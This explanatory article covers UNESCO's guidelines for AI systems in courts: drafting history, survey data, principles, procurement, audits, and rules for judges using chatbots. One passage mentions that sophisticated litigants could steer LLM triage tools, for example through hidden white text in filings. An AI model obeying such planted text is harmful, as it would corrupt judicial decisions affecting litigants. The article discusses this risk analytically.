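# UNESCO Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals

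## How and why did UNESCO write guidelines on AI in courts?

UNESCO's *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals* set out principles and recommendations for judges, court staff and the bodies that run courts. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science, culture and communication, published them on 3 December 2025 in response to the "rapid, uneven adoption" of artificial intelligence (AI) in justice systems. They are soft law, meaning written standards that guide conduct but are not legally binding. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports in *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* that UNESCO intends them as a reference point for national and local rules.

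An earlier version, the consultation draft, went out for public comment in August 2024. It has thirteen principles. The final guidelines have fifteen.

### What courts were already doing with AI

Courts were using AI well before chatbots arrived. *Draft UNESCO Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts* (Gutiérrez, 2024) uses a broad UNESCO definition of an AI system as a computational system that can "process data and information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour". It gives two older examples from supreme courts. In Brazil, VICTOR identifies which of thousands of appeals meet the "general repercussion" requirement, a test of whether a case matters beyond its own parties. In India, SUVAS translates documents between English and ten local languages.

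The stakes differ widely among these tools. A bad translation is a nuisance that a reader may well catch. VICTOR, in use since 2019, does screening that people used to do, so Sabra argues in *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems* that it comes close to deciding which appeals the court will hear.

Generative AI came next. It produces text, images or sound in response to an instruction. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of generative AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text and produce text. Judges in Argentina have used LLMs to summarise their decisions in plain language. Fortune (2024) reported that Brazil's government, a party to many lawsuits, had turned to ChatGPT to analyse pending cases and flag those that needed action. LLM use also led to errors, and Gutiérrez lists the United States, South Africa and Brazil as countries where judges or lawyers had signed documents that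 cited nonexistent rulings.

A court has to buy or build a tool like VICTOR, and somebody has to approve it, but a judge can open ChatGPT in a browser without asking anyone. Miriam Stankovich, a main author of an earlier UNESCO toolkit on AI for judges, stressed this distinction between organisational and individual use at a UNESCO event in May 2024. Digital Watch's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary* (2024) transcribes the event. The consultation draft makes the same distinction, with one set of recommendations for judicial bodies (courts, tribunals and the organisations that govern them) and another for individual judges and court staff.

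### The Global Judges Initiative

UNESCO's work on AI in courts grew out of its training for judges and prosecutors on freedom of expression and the safety of journalists. Its Global Judges Initiative has taught the international standards on these subjects since the early 2010s. According to Digital Watch, Tawfik Jelassi, UNESCO's assistant director-general for communication and information, told the May 2024 event that this work had reached 36,000 people in 160 countries.

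UNESCO added AI later, starting a programme on AI and the rule of law in 2022 and following it with the toolkit and a free online course. According to Jelassi, close to 6,000 people took the course in its first run. The teaching has continued since the guidelines came out. UNDP's *Strengthening Judicial Capacity on the Ethical and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a three-day training in Bangkok for 27 judges from 13 countries. In May 2026, Türkiye's higher education council, YÖK (2026), advertised a new UNESCO course with the University of Oxford and circulated the guidelines with it.

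### The 2023 survey

To show that guidelines were needed, UNESCO relied mainly on a survey of judicial operators from late 2023. UNESCO uses that term for anyone with an active legal role in proceedings (judges, court staff, prosecutors and lawyers). *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) reports 563 replies from 96 countries.

UNESCO usually quotes three results. Of those who replied, 93% were familiar with AI, 44% had used it for work, and 9% belonged to organisations that had issued guidelines or given training. The 93% includes everyone who reported at least slight knowledge of AI. In Sabra's breakdown, 31% called themselves highly knowledgeable, 41% moderately and 20% slightly, while 7% knew nothing about it. Gutiérrez and Peralta add that half of the 44% had used AI once or about monthly, so regular users made up just over a fifth of the sample.

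How people got the tools is arguably the more worrying result. Juan David Gutiérrez, who helped UNESCO design and run the survey, told the May 2024 event that 71% of users relied on free versions and 12% paid for their own subscription. Only 16% had a tool from their organisation. Free chatbots may pass what a user types to third parties, which is serious when the text comes from a case file. The most common use was searching for information, including case law, and these searches can return invented rulings. According to Sabra, about 6% used AI output without checking it.

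These numbers may not hold for judicial operators in general. UNESCO sent the questionnaire to its own global network of judicial operators, who have had some contact with the agency, many of them presumably through its courses. Those interested in AI were also probably more likely to reply. Colombian data in Gutiérrez and Peralta also suggest that UNESCO's respondents were unusually familiar with AI. Of the 1,391 judges and staff who answered a similar questionnaire at the start of an AI course, 63% reported minimal knowledge of AI, whereas 27% of UNESCO's respondents were only somewhat familiar with it or not familiar at all. The Colombians had signed up to learn about AI, so they are not a random sample either. Brazil's National Council of Justice used a more reliable method in 2024, sending its questionnaire to every active magistrate and staff member in the country. Replies came from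 1,681 magistrates and more than 16,000 staff, but these were only about 9% and 6% of those asked.

The UNESCO survey also averaged only six replies per country, too few to draw reliable conclusions about any one judiciary. Diaz-Morales (2025), in *AI and Gender in the Judicial System*, points out that it has no analysis by gender. The survey is decent evidence that by late 2023 legal professionals in many countries were using chatbots at work with little institutional support, but it can't be used to estimate the share of the world's judges who did so.

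The 9% figure describes employers. According to Gutiérrez's consultation draft, 9% of respondents "reported that their organizations had issued guidelines or provided AI-related training". OlarteMoure's law firm page *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary* misreports this as only 9% of judicial operators having received AI training, and a UNESCO news release (2024) makes nearly the same mistake. Judges may have taken courses elsewhere, and some whose courts issued guidelines may have had no training. Tatevik Grigoryan of UNESCO gave a separate figure for individuals, telling a panel in June 2025 that 4% of respondents had training in AI, according to the rough machine transcript in Digital Watch's *Judiciary engagement* (2025).

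About nine in ten respondents thought it would be relevant for UNESCO to publish guidelines, though this may reflect the fact that they came from UNESCO's own network. A large majority also said that mandatory regulation would be desirable, but UNESCO guidelines cannot provide it.

### Three drafts and a consultation

Gutiérrez, an associate professor at the University of Los Andes in Colombia, also wrote the first draft. He drew on UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, its toolkits, the survey, and outside literature, including the few sets of court rules that then existed, from Australia, Brazil, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

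Twenty outside experts commented in workshops and in writing during May and June 2024. Three were sitting or retired judges, including Jean Aloise Ndiaye of Senegal's Supreme Court. Most of the others were academics, practising lawyers and policy specialists. The Spanish edition, *Directrices de la UNESCO para el uso de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (Gutiérrez, 2024), lists seven reviewers from within UNESCO and credits the European Commission with funding the project. A second draft followed in June and a third, the consultation draft, in July.

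Much of the vocabulary describes ways of checking an AI system before or after it goes into use. An algorithmic impact assessment is done before deployment and studies the harm the system could do to rights and to society. An algorithmic audit examines a system already in use for compliance, bias, security or performance. An algorithmic impact evaluation also comes after deployment, and studies how the system has affected people. Human oversight, a phrase that recurs throughout the debate, means that people must keep control of an AI system and not leave decisions about rights to it alone.

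UNESCO (2024) announced the consultation on 2 August, in English, with a deadline of 5 September. It asked respondents whether the principles were adequate, which ones to add or delete, and whether generative AI needed its own principles. It also asked what further rules judicial bodies and individual judges should follow. Professional networks helped spread the call. For example, the International Association of Prosecutors passed it to its members in *UNESCO Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems*. Five weeks was a short time to consult on a text meant for courts worldwide, especially in only one language.

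UNESCO kept gathering views after the deadline. In September it spoke with judicial actors from Nepal and then held a closed session with South Asian lawyers and scholars. According to UNESCO, the Sri Lankan lawyer Viranjana Herath warned at the closed session that AI brings outside technology into critical decisions, and called for limits on third parties' influence over what courts produce. Shruti Narayan of the digital rights organisation Access Now was more concerned about evidence, because standards for collecting it are already weak and a new tool could make matters worse.

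In December 2024 Gutiérrez reported on the results at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual United Nations meeting on internet policy. IGF's *Guidelines for the use of AI Systems* (2024) transcribes the session, in which he counted 92 individuals and organisations from 41 countries, plus collective contributions from the judiciary and from UNESCO events. On the same panel, Linda Bonyo, founder of the Lawyers Hub in Kenya, complained that countries copy and paste legislation that does not fit them. Judge Eliamani Laltaika of the High Court of Tanzania, also on the panel, hoped that judiciaries would be able to customise the guidelines.

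Gutiérrez gave the number of submissions, 92, but did not describe their contents. Neither UNESCO's news releases from the period nor reports of the launch mention a published set of comments or a reply to them. Without one, outsiders have no good way to tell which objections UNESCO accepted or rejected.

### A year late

The timetable in Gutiérrez's consultation draft ends with publication in November 2024. The official page for the December session, IGF's *Guidelines for the use of AI Systems by Judiciary* (2024), still presents the text as a draft, but Gutiérrez told the audience he was sure UNESCO would publish the new version "very soon". Six months later, Grigoryan spoke of a draft that UNESCO had launched in May 2025, though the transcript of that panel is badly garbled and she may have meant something else. UNESCO launched the guidelines on 4 December 2025 at the Athens Roundtable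 on AI and the Rule of Law, which met in London that year.

None of these accounts explains the delay, which meant that the survey was two years old when the guidelines appeared. Laltaika had said at the June 2025 panel that the 2023 results might no longer reflect what was happening, and at the IGF in 2024 he had already called the common stories about ChatGPT's inaccuracy out of date.

The number of principles rose from thirteen in the consultation draft to fifteen, but it is hard to establish what else changed in the text. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025) and Daily Sun's *UNESCO outlines ethical rules for AI use in courts* (2025) both report fifteen principles. The first highlights human oversight, auditability and ethical use, and the second names transparency, accountability, human oversight, human rights and the involvement of many stakeholders.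 All of these themes were already in the draft, so the reports do not identify the two additions. The additions may not be new ideas, because the draft groups several ideas under one heading. Its first principle, for example, covers fairness, non-discrimination, procedural fairness and personal data.

Some accounts also inflate the consultation. Daily Sun says UNESCO consulted experts from more than 160 countries, "involving over 36,000 judicial actors". Jelassi gave those figures in May 2024, before the public consultation opened, to describe a decade of training on free expression and journalists' safety. Digital Watch distinguishes the training from the consultation, reporting that the Judges' Initiative trained 36,000 people and that it helped to shape and peer-review the guidelines. The documented contributors are the twenty outside experts, the UNESCO reviewers, the 92 respondents and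 the participants in a handful of events.

### Legal status

UNESCO's member states adopted the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence at the General Conference, where each has a vote. The Recommendation does not bind states as a treaty would, but UNESCO's constitution requires governments to submit it to their competent national authorities and report on what they have done about it.

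The court guidelines appear to have had no such vote. The published timetable goes from public comments to a final text to the launch, with no step for member states, and none of the reports of the launch mentions their approval. UNESCO did hold a closed roundtable on the guidelines for United Nations member states, but it took place on 15 December 2025, almost two weeks after publication, according to Paul, Weiss' *Katherine Forrest to Discuss AI Guidelines at UN Roundtable* (2025). The Spanish consultation draft carries a notice that the views in it are the authors' own and do not commit UNESCO.

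In the same week, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), a body of member-state experts, formally adopted its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) at a plenary meeting on 4 and 5 December 2025. Both texts are soft law, but CEPEJ's has the formal approval of an intergovernmental body.

The authority of UNESCO's guidelines comes from the Recommendation they build on and the people who worked on them. They bind judges only where a judicial body or legislature has made them a local rule. Colombia's judiciary was the first to adopt guidelines of its own with UNESCO's help.

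## What do the guidelines ask of a court that adopts an AI system?

According to CADE, the final guidelines make recommendations to courts for every stage of an AI system's life, from design and procurement to deployment and ongoing evaluation. Gutiérrez's consultation draft covers the same stages with thirteen principles, which apply to both judicial bodies and individuals, and twenty recommendations for judicial bodies alone.

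### The thirteen principles

| Principle | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1. Protection of human rights | Keep proceedings fair, avoid discrimination and protect personal data |
| 2. Proportionality | Use AI for legitimate ends that are in proportion to the context |
| 3. Safety | Prevent unwanted harm, and deal with it if it happens |
| 4. Information security | Keep confidential information confidential |
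| 5. Awareness and informed use | Know a tool's purpose, limits and risks before using it |
| 6. Transparent use | Tell people when and how the court uses AI |
| 7. Accountability and auditability | Give reasons for adopting a tool, keep its outputs traceable and let auditors in |
| 8. Explainability | Choose systems whose inputs, outputs and workings people can understand |
| 9. Accuracy and reliability | Choose systems that give correct results in a range of situations |
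| 10. Human oversight | Never leave decisions that could harm people's rights to AI alone |
| 11. Human-centric design | Use AI to add to people's abilities, and respect their dignity and autonomy |
| 12. Responsibility | Answer for whatever the court or judge decides with AI's help |
| 13. Multi-stakeholder governance and collaboration | Consult the people a system affects, including marginalised groups, throughout its life |

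Transparent use concerns the court's conduct towards the public, whereas explainability is a property of the AI system. For example, a court could announce on its website that software ranks its appeals, even if nobody at the court could explain why the software ranked a particular appeal last. The two overlap somewhat in the draft, because transparent use also includes telling people how the tools work.

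The draft distinguishes accountability from responsibility. Accountability means giving reasons and keeping records, so that others can see why the court adopted a tool and how the tool produced its results. Responsibility means bearing the consequences. A court that acts on a wrong output has to answer for the decision even if its records are good, though the supplier may also be liable if the system was defective.

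### Before the purchase

In an invented example, an appeal court receives 20,000 appeals a year, and clerks read each one to decide how urgent it is. A company offers software that would do the sorting, and its speed is tempting. In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, a report to the UN General Assembly, the special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers cites an estimate that Brazil's VICTOR system needs a couple of seconds for an admissibility check that takes a person 44 minutes on average (Satterthwaite, 2025).

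Under the draft, a court should first establish that AI is necessary, proportionate and suitable for the task, and that it fits the court's objectives. If the clerks finish sorting within two days and appeals then wait fourteen months for a judge, faster sorting will barely shorten the wait. Satterthwaite also wants courts to consider simpler alternatives. For example, a box on the appeal form for "appellant in custody" might replace much of the sorting. Courts often seem to skip this step. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) finds that developers of judicial tools often pursue technology for its own sake, and that the results do not always meet a real need.

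The court should next carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, which should recommend ways to prevent, reduce, monitor and redress any harm it identifies. The assessment may also recommend against deploying the tool. The court should open the assessment to public consultation. Gutiérrez refers courts to UNESCO's own ethical impact assessment tool and lists Dutch and Canadian government models among the alternatives.

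The recommendation's heading covers all AI systems, but its text singles out those that support decision-making. A supplier would probably describe sorting cases by urgency as administrative, but that would be a poor reason to skip the assessment. As Satterthwaite points out, administrative acts can affect rights as much as rulings do, and there may be no meaningful way to appeal them. For example, a prisoner whose appeal is classed as less urgent could serve the whole sentence before anyone hears it.

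The draft is also loose about when the assessment should happen. It only has to come before deployment, which could be months after the court has signed a contract and paid. By then, the court will be reluctant to accept a bad result. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, a survey of court AI rules in many jurisdictions, lists impact assessment before procurement in the phases of Connecticut's framework, which is a better order.

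The duty to consult applies before adoption and expressly covers management tools that can significantly affect fundamental rights. The invented court would need to consult prisoners' groups, legal aid lawyers, people who file without a lawyer, and its own clerks.

The court should also ask the supplier what the tool is suitable for, what maintenance it needs, what its limits are and what data it was trained on. One format the draft mentions for this information is the model card, a short document that sets out a model's intended uses and its test results for different groups of people. In the example, if the supplier trained the software on clerks' past rankings, and those clerks tended to rank handwritten appeals at the bottom, the software will probably do the same.

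### The contract

A court needs the supplier's cooperation to audit an AI system, and is best placed to get it while it can still choose another supplier. Under the draft guidelines, the supplier should agree to allow and assist audits by the court or an outside firm it hires. The system's terms of use should also fit local law and the judiciary's own standards. Similarly, the Scottish courts service undertakes to include clauses on ethical AI use, data protection and privacy in its supplier contracts, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission.

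Satterthwaite adds two points that the draft leaves out. States should keep ownership of their data, and they should not commit to a permanent licence fee or risk losing access to their own data and custom-built systems. Without such terms, the invented court could lose both the software and its record of every urgency ranking if it stopped paying after five years.

### While the tool is running

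For tools that play a part in decisions, Gutiérrez recommends a risk management system with clear roles and procedures. If a tool is defective or appears to be having negative effects, the court should suspend it and investigate. The court also needs traceable records of what the tool did. For systems that a court builds itself, the draft specifies logging.

Suppose in the fifth month a clerk at the invented court notices appeals from prisoners piling up in the slow queue. The clerk files an incident report, the court switches the tool off, and the logs show which appeals the tool ranked and how. Staff then sort those appeals again by hand, which is possible only if the court has kept people who know how.

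For this to work, staff need training in what the tool can do and how to judge its output. The court also needs its own guidelines on permitted tools, permitted and prohibited uses, and how to report incidents. Few courts had them at the time of UNESCO's survey. The final guidelines may go further than the draft in monitoring how people use AI. Marval's *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*, a note from an Argentine law firm, reports a recommendation that judicial authorities periodically assess how their members use it. The draft's periodic reviews cover the systems a court has adopted, so they could miss a judge who uses a free chatbot in a browser.

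The draft covers cybersecurity briefly. It recommends that courts take technical, managerial and human measures against attacks, and that a cloud provider's protection match local law and the court's own standards. In a massive 2025 attack cited by CEPEJ, attackers got into the United States federal court system through a critical vulnerability. CEPEJ suggests a "zero trust" design, in which the network checks every user and device before granting access to case files.

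### Evaluation and the public register

Once the tool has been running for a while, the court should carry out an algorithmic impact evaluation, which can lead to a different conclusion from an audit. For example, an audit might find that the urgency tool agrees with experienced clerks on 94 of every 100 appeals, as the contract requires, while an evaluation might find that most of the other six came from appellants without a lawyer, who then waited eight months longer than they should have.

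The court should publish periodic reports on the tool's impact and performance. It should also tell the public how each of its AI systems works, how the court uses it and what this means for decisions. The draft suggests publishing this information in an online register that the judiciary updates at least once a year, with the date of the last update clearly shown.

CEPEJ already runs a public register covering all of Europe and some other countries. It lists 176 tools, 51 of them added in 2025, and 14 of the new ones deal with triage, case allocation or workflow. Each entry gives the tool's name, a short description, the year of deployment, the development status, the country and the intended users. The entries help lawyers find out what tools exist but don't show how often they make mistakes, and in many cases nobody may know. CEPEJ reports that countries have not yet set up systematic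 ways to collect and analyse data on what these applications do. It also knows of no evidence that AI makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate, though AI reportedly makes legal work faster.

Publishing this information could help litigants game the system. A company that files hundreds of appeals a year could work out which phrases send a case to the front of the queue. Satterthwaite thinks sophisticated users could manipulate triage tools built on LLMs. According to Above the Law's *AI In The Courtroom*, Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana has raised the possibility that hidden white text in court filings could steer an AI tool.

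Secrecy has drawbacks too. Satterthwaite describes a Polish system for allocating cases to judges that gave one judge 56 cases in a single draw and others few or none. Nobody had published its source code, and a Warsaw court has asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to rule on the system. A sensible compromise for the invented court would be to publish its criteria for urgency and the tool's error rates, but show the exact weights only to auditors.

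### Personal data and open judgments

Court files contain medical records, addresses, children's names and other private information. Gutiérrez's draft therefore includes general rules on who may access data, along with three specific protections. Courts should prefer systems that need as little personal data as possible. They should write consent protocols so that parties know how AI tools will use their data and have some control over it. They should also anonymise the data that AI processes, especially in databases of rulings.

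Consent is the weakest of these. A defendant doesn't choose to be in court, and may reasonably fear that refusing will annoy the judge or delay the case. Appeals also contain data about witnesses and victims, and the court may have no practical way to ask for their consent. The invented court could let appellants choose to have a clerk sort their appeals, but only if the clerk's queue moved as fast as the software's.

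Using minimal data can also make it harder to check for bias. To find out whether the urgency tool disadvantages a minority, the court has to know which appellants belong to that minority, which is the kind of sensitive information it is supposed to avoid collecting. The draft does not resolve this conflict. One option would be to let auditors hold the data separately.

The draft recognises a conflict between anonymisation and open access to judgments. Journalists and researchers need to read rulings, and developers need open data to build legal tools. Removing names protects the parties but makes it harder to see, for example, whether a court favours one large company. The draft leaves the balance to each country's laws on court records and privacy, which is probably all a worldwide text can do.

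Under the draft, courts should prohibit or restrict generative AI tools whose providers train on users' instructions or let third parties see them. Switzerland's Chat-TF, which CEPEJ describes, removes names from a query before sending it to an outside chatbot, so the provider does not receive them. It then puts the names back into the answer.

### Labels and certificates

For generative AI, the draft adds measures to protect the authenticity of documents. Courts should clearly label all AI-generated legal documents, evidence presentations and judicial opinions as AI-assisted, and record when and how someone used AI to create or change them. If the invented court's tool also wrote a short summary of each appeal, the summary would carry a label on the judge's screen. The rule is harder to apply to documents that a person wrote and an AI tool then translated or polished, because it doesn't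 settle how much AI involvement requires a label.

Courts should also develop certification protocols to verify that AI tools meet ethical guidelines and legal standards of accuracy and reliability. Gutiérrez gives the example of a tool for analysing evidence, which would need a certificate before a court relied on it. The idea is good in outline, but the draft does not specify who would issue certificates, what error rate would be acceptable or how long a certificate would last. Suppliers update their models often, so a certificate for last year's version may be a poor guide to the current one.

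### What compliance costs

To follow all these recommendations, the hypothetical court would need lawyers to write the assessment and the consent protocol, engineers to read the logs, someone to run the consultation, and money for an outside auditor, but it might well have only one IT technician. The draft sets no lighter duties for small or poor courts, although some provisions, such as the risk management system, apply only to tools involved in decisions.

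Even the groundwork can be expensive. Satterthwaite mentions a virtual assistant that covers only the law on housing repairs in New York City. Five people spent 13 months just gathering and digitising the material for it. Many countries have no complete digital collection of their laws and judgments. She recommends that states fund their judiciaries to develop and adopt guidelines, but UNESCO can't require them to.

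A demanding standard has some merit, since a court probably shouldn't buy a tool that determines who waits if it can't afford to check it. But the courts with the least money often have the longest backlogs, and so the most to gain, and some will buy the tool without doing the checks.

The obvious way to reduce this work is to share it. A national judicial council could assess a tool once for all its courts, and nothing in the draft prevents this. Brazil has partly adopted this approach. A draft resolution of its National Council of Justice (2025) describes Sinapses, a common platform where courts store, test, distribute and audit AI models, and tells courts to prioritize tools they can share. Gradual adoption, which Marval reports is part of the final guidelines, would also help. The invented court could start with one type of appeal and have clerks sort the same cases in parallel for six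 months.

### If the supplier refuses to disclose

The draft places weak demands on suppliers. Access to key information "may require" them to disclose how they built a model and what data they used, but no provision covers what a court should do if a supplier refuses. It follows that the court should not adopt the tool, because the draft recommends adopting only explainable tools and the court can't complete its impact assessment without the information.

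A court can reject a supplier more easily when others sell similar tools. According to Satterthwaite, few companies do, which creates a risk of lock-in, and trade secrecy claims may leave judiciaries without enough information to assess error and bias. She does not say how often suppliers have refused to give courts this information, so the scale of the problem is unclear. In a related area, she reports that American courts have admitted evidence from the gunshot detector ShotSpotter in 200 criminal cases, while its developers used trade secret claims to keep the source code from scrutiny.

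A court can still learn a lot about an AI system without seeing its source code. The Brazilian draft requires systems to be auditable in practice, but auditors do not need unrestricted access to source code as long as there are effective ways to oversee the use of data and the automated decisions. The invented court could run 2,000 old appeals through the software and compare its rankings with those of experienced clerks. This would reveal many of the software's errors and whom they affect, but not why they happen or whether the next update will bring new ones.

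### No one to enforce the rules

The draft guidelines set no penalties, create no complaints body and do not require judicial bodies to report to UNESCO. A court assesses its own tool, commissions its own audit and decides whether the results justify suspending the tool. The main check is publication, which lets lawyers and journalists challenge a bad assessment, but the guidelines set no consequence for a court that publishes nothing.

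Brazil's tougher version would give the National Council of Justice a national committee that could raise a tool's risk level or order an impact assessment, on its own initiative or on request. Courts would have to correct or suspend a biased tool, and discontinue it if they could not remove the bias. Open Government Partnership (2025) proposes an independent, well-resourced body to monitor procurement and results, hear complaints from the public and investigate unfair decisions.

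An outside overseer is awkward for courts, however, because a government could use it to pressure judges. Satterthwaite insists that judges themselves should decide on any AI that might affect their work. A committee under a judicial council, as in Brazil, fits that principle better than a ministry.

### Private suppliers and pressure to adopt

Stephen Embry, the lawyer who wrote the Above the Law article, lists three risks to the rule of law. Private companies control the technology and put profit ahead of judicial independence. AI can influence judgments subtly, since even a summary may shape which facts a judge considers. Courts also face public pressure to adopt AI without adequate safeguards. In a short notice on Legal Tech Monitor, Embry attributes all three risks to the new guidelines. The full article attributes them to a UNESCO publication about the guidelines, so they may not appear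 in the final text.

The consultation draft treats independence as a value to protect and as one of the objectives an AI system should fit, but none of its recommendations deals specifically with a supplier's influence over judges. That influence can be unintentional. If the company behind the urgency tool updated it to rank commercial disputes as more pressing than evictions, the company would change the court's priorities without any judge's agreement. The court's best protection would be to set the criteria itself and require notice of every change.

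The necessity test gives a court under pressure to adopt an AI system grounds to refuse, but only if the court is the buyer, and often it isn't. In Spain, according to CEPEJ, the justice ministry provides LexNET, the platform through which lawyers and courts exchange documents, and a suite of AI services for analysing and anonymising them. The draft addresses its recommendations to judicial bodies. A judge whose ministry has already chosen the software can ask to see the impact assessment but cannot negotiate the contract.

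## What do the guidelines allow and forbid a judge to do with AI?

Under Gutiérrez's consultation draft, a judge may use AI for most kinds of work but may not leave a decision about someone's rights to it. The general principle on human oversight is that courts and judges should not "rely exclusively" on AI for decisions, or automate entire processes, that may harm people's rights and freedoms. Under a recommendation for individuals, a judge should not rely entirely on AI to decide the merits of a case or procedural issues that may affect human rights. Judicial bodies should also prohibit the use of generative AI for the "unilateral generation of binding legal decisions" or to fabricate evidence.

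The words "exclusively", "entirely" and "unilateral" describe only extreme cases. A judge who reads the file, asks a system who should win and then agrees with it has not relied on it exclusively. Gutiérrez anticipates this, since the parties' right to contest covers decisions "informed by the outputs produced by AI predictive tools". The judge should use such outputs to complement legal analysis from other sources, but the draft sets no minimum for that analysis. Under the matching rule, courts should ensure human control and supervision "or at least monitoring", which is a low bar.

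The final guidelines may be stricter than the draft. Marval reports that they oppose letting automated systems exert "decisive influence" over judicial decisions. That would cover a judge who would have ruled the other way without the AI, though this seems very hard to prove. Saad, in *UNESCO Just Drew the Red Lines for AI in Courts*, a commentary on the final text, goes further and interprets the guidelines as forbidding any system that predicts outcomes or proposes sentences. Neither the draft nor Marval's summary contains a ban that wide.

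### Rules for everyday use

| What a judge might do | Position in the consultation draft |
|---|---|
| Summarise, translate, correct grammar, make a text more readable, draft emails and basic legal documents | Allowed, if the judge checks the output |
| Look for material the judge already knows and can evaluate | Allowed, if the judge checks the output |
| Use a general-purpose LLM for legal analysis, or to research an unfamiliar area | Advised against as unreliable |
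| Consult a system that suggests an outcome | Not banned, but it can't be the only basis for the decision |
| Type personal or confidential data into an external chatbot | Forbidden |
| Let AI issue a binding decision, or use it to fabricate evidence | Courts should prohibit it |

A judge should treat anything typed into a public chatbot as if everyone could read it, because most companies that offer free access use the inputs to train future models. Deleting the names from a custody dispute may not be enough, since details such as a lottery win in a town of 900 people can still identify the family.

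Under the guidelines, a judge should check every output against reliable sources before using it in a legal document. Gutiérrez warns that LLMs can produce fictitious laws and rulings in convincing prose. The rule is sensible, but it uses up some of the time that AI saves, because properly checking a summary of a 400-page file requires somebody to read the file.

Judges should disclose when they use AI, which tool and version they used, and how it could affect the people in the case. They should put generated text in quotation marks with a citation. The judge takes responsibility for the result and has to provide more information later if it is needed to establish who was at fault. The parties should get an adequate opportunity to contest the decision, along with basic information on how the system works, how its developer trained it, what the judge entered and how the output informed the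 ruling.

If the court has not done an impact assessment of a tool, the judge should choose one that its provider or outside experts have tested. A judge who notices that a tool could harm people's rights should stop using it and tell the court.

### A judge drafts a ruling with a chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a landlord wants to evict a tenant who owes rent, and the tenant argues that the notice to leave was two days too short. The judge reads the file, hears both sides and decides that the notice was invalid. She then asks a public chatbot to draft four paragraphs on the law of notice periods.

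The judge leaves the names, the address and the tenant's medical history out of her prompt. The chatbot returns four paragraphs that cite three appeal rulings, and she looks each one up. One is relevant, one concerns commercial leases, and one does not exist. She removes the last two and rewrites the argument that depended on them. In her ruling, she puts the chatbot's text in quotation marks, names the tool and its version, and states that she had reached her decision before using it. The landlord can argue on appeal that the second paragraph misstates the law.

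The quotation marks are awkward because by this point the judge has cut half of the generated text and reworded most of the rest. A page of quoted fragments would be close to unreadable. The parties would probably learn more from a note listing the paragraphs that AI helped to draft.

Now suppose she had asked the chatbot whether the notice was valid before she opened the file. She could still comply with the draft as long as she did her own analysis, checked the output and disclosed it, but she would have started with an answer in mind. Judge Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, avoids this. He sometimes has AI draft a ruling in an area he knows well, but only after he has decided the case (Minnesota Lawyer, 2026).

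Few of his colleagues seem to go even that far. Rodriguez co-wrote a survey of 112 US federal judges, more than 60% of whom had used AI at least once in their judicial work. According to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), 1.8% said they used it to draft orders, opinions or other filed documents, 4.5% to "inform decisions" and 1.8% to "make decisions". The last figure is about two judges, who were doing what the draft forbids if they meant that literally.

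### False citations in the High Court

In 2025 Frederick Ayinde's lawyers cited five authorities that did not exist in a case against the London borough of Haringey. Regan (2025) points out in *The insider* that there is no accepted explanation of where they came from, although AI is the main suspected source. The High Court considered the matter together with a dispute involving Qatar National Bank and gave a joint judgment on 6 June, *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). ICLR's law report, *R (Ayinde) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2025), classes the judgment as guidance on lawyers' duties when they research with AI and on courts' powers when lawyers breach those duties. Digital Watch gives misuse of AI in the High Court as a reason for UNESCO's guidelines.

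The verification rule would have caught the five citations, because looking up a case in a law database exposes a fake whether a chatbot or a person invented it. However, the draft addresses judges and court staff, and only suggests that lawyers could adapt its rules. Its verification rule covers output from AI that the judge or staff used, so a court could follow it and still miss a fake ruling in a lawyer's argument.

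PYMNTS reports that two US judges acknowledged in 2025 that staff members had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors. The draft guidelines cover this situation because their rules for individuals apply to support staff.

### Can AI steer a judge who still signs the ruling?

The main objection to the oversight rule is that a judge's signature is weak evidence of real oversight. Satterthwaite warns that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answers uncritically, could make the human contribution ineffective. She also cites UNESCO's own toolkit for judges, which warns that judges may stop explaining why they reached a decision and start justifying why they did not follow the system. They may also suffer reprisals for departing from its advice. For example, if a judge releases a defendant whom the software rated high risk and the defendant reoffends, people will ask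 why the judge didn't follow the rating, so following it is safer for the judge.

Most research on this concerns risk scores in criminal courts, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review in *Man and Machine* (2026). In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, some judges received scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a US tool for decisions on release before trial. They followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the scores. The 70% doesn't measure the tool's influence, because the judges would have agreed with many of the recommendations anyway. In a laboratory study, participants who saw algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the effects have been modest at most and see no sign of over-reliance.

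Data from Virginia make this less reassuring. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in which judges saw a score for each offender's risk of reoffending. The scores led judges to impose markedly less jail time on low-risk offenders, but the judges still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. Other research on Virginia, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, found that Black offenders tended to get longer sentences when judges departed from the algorithm's advice, so more human discretion does not always make decisions fairer.

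These findings may not carry over to chatbots, because a risk score is a number, whereas a chatbot can also supply the reasons for a ruling. The best evidence on chatbots comes from *Courts of Tomorrow*, for which Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,559 volunteer trial judges in Pakistan. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes. They gave 1,197 judges the tool with training in how to use it, and 180 judges the tool with a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 took the general course without the tool.

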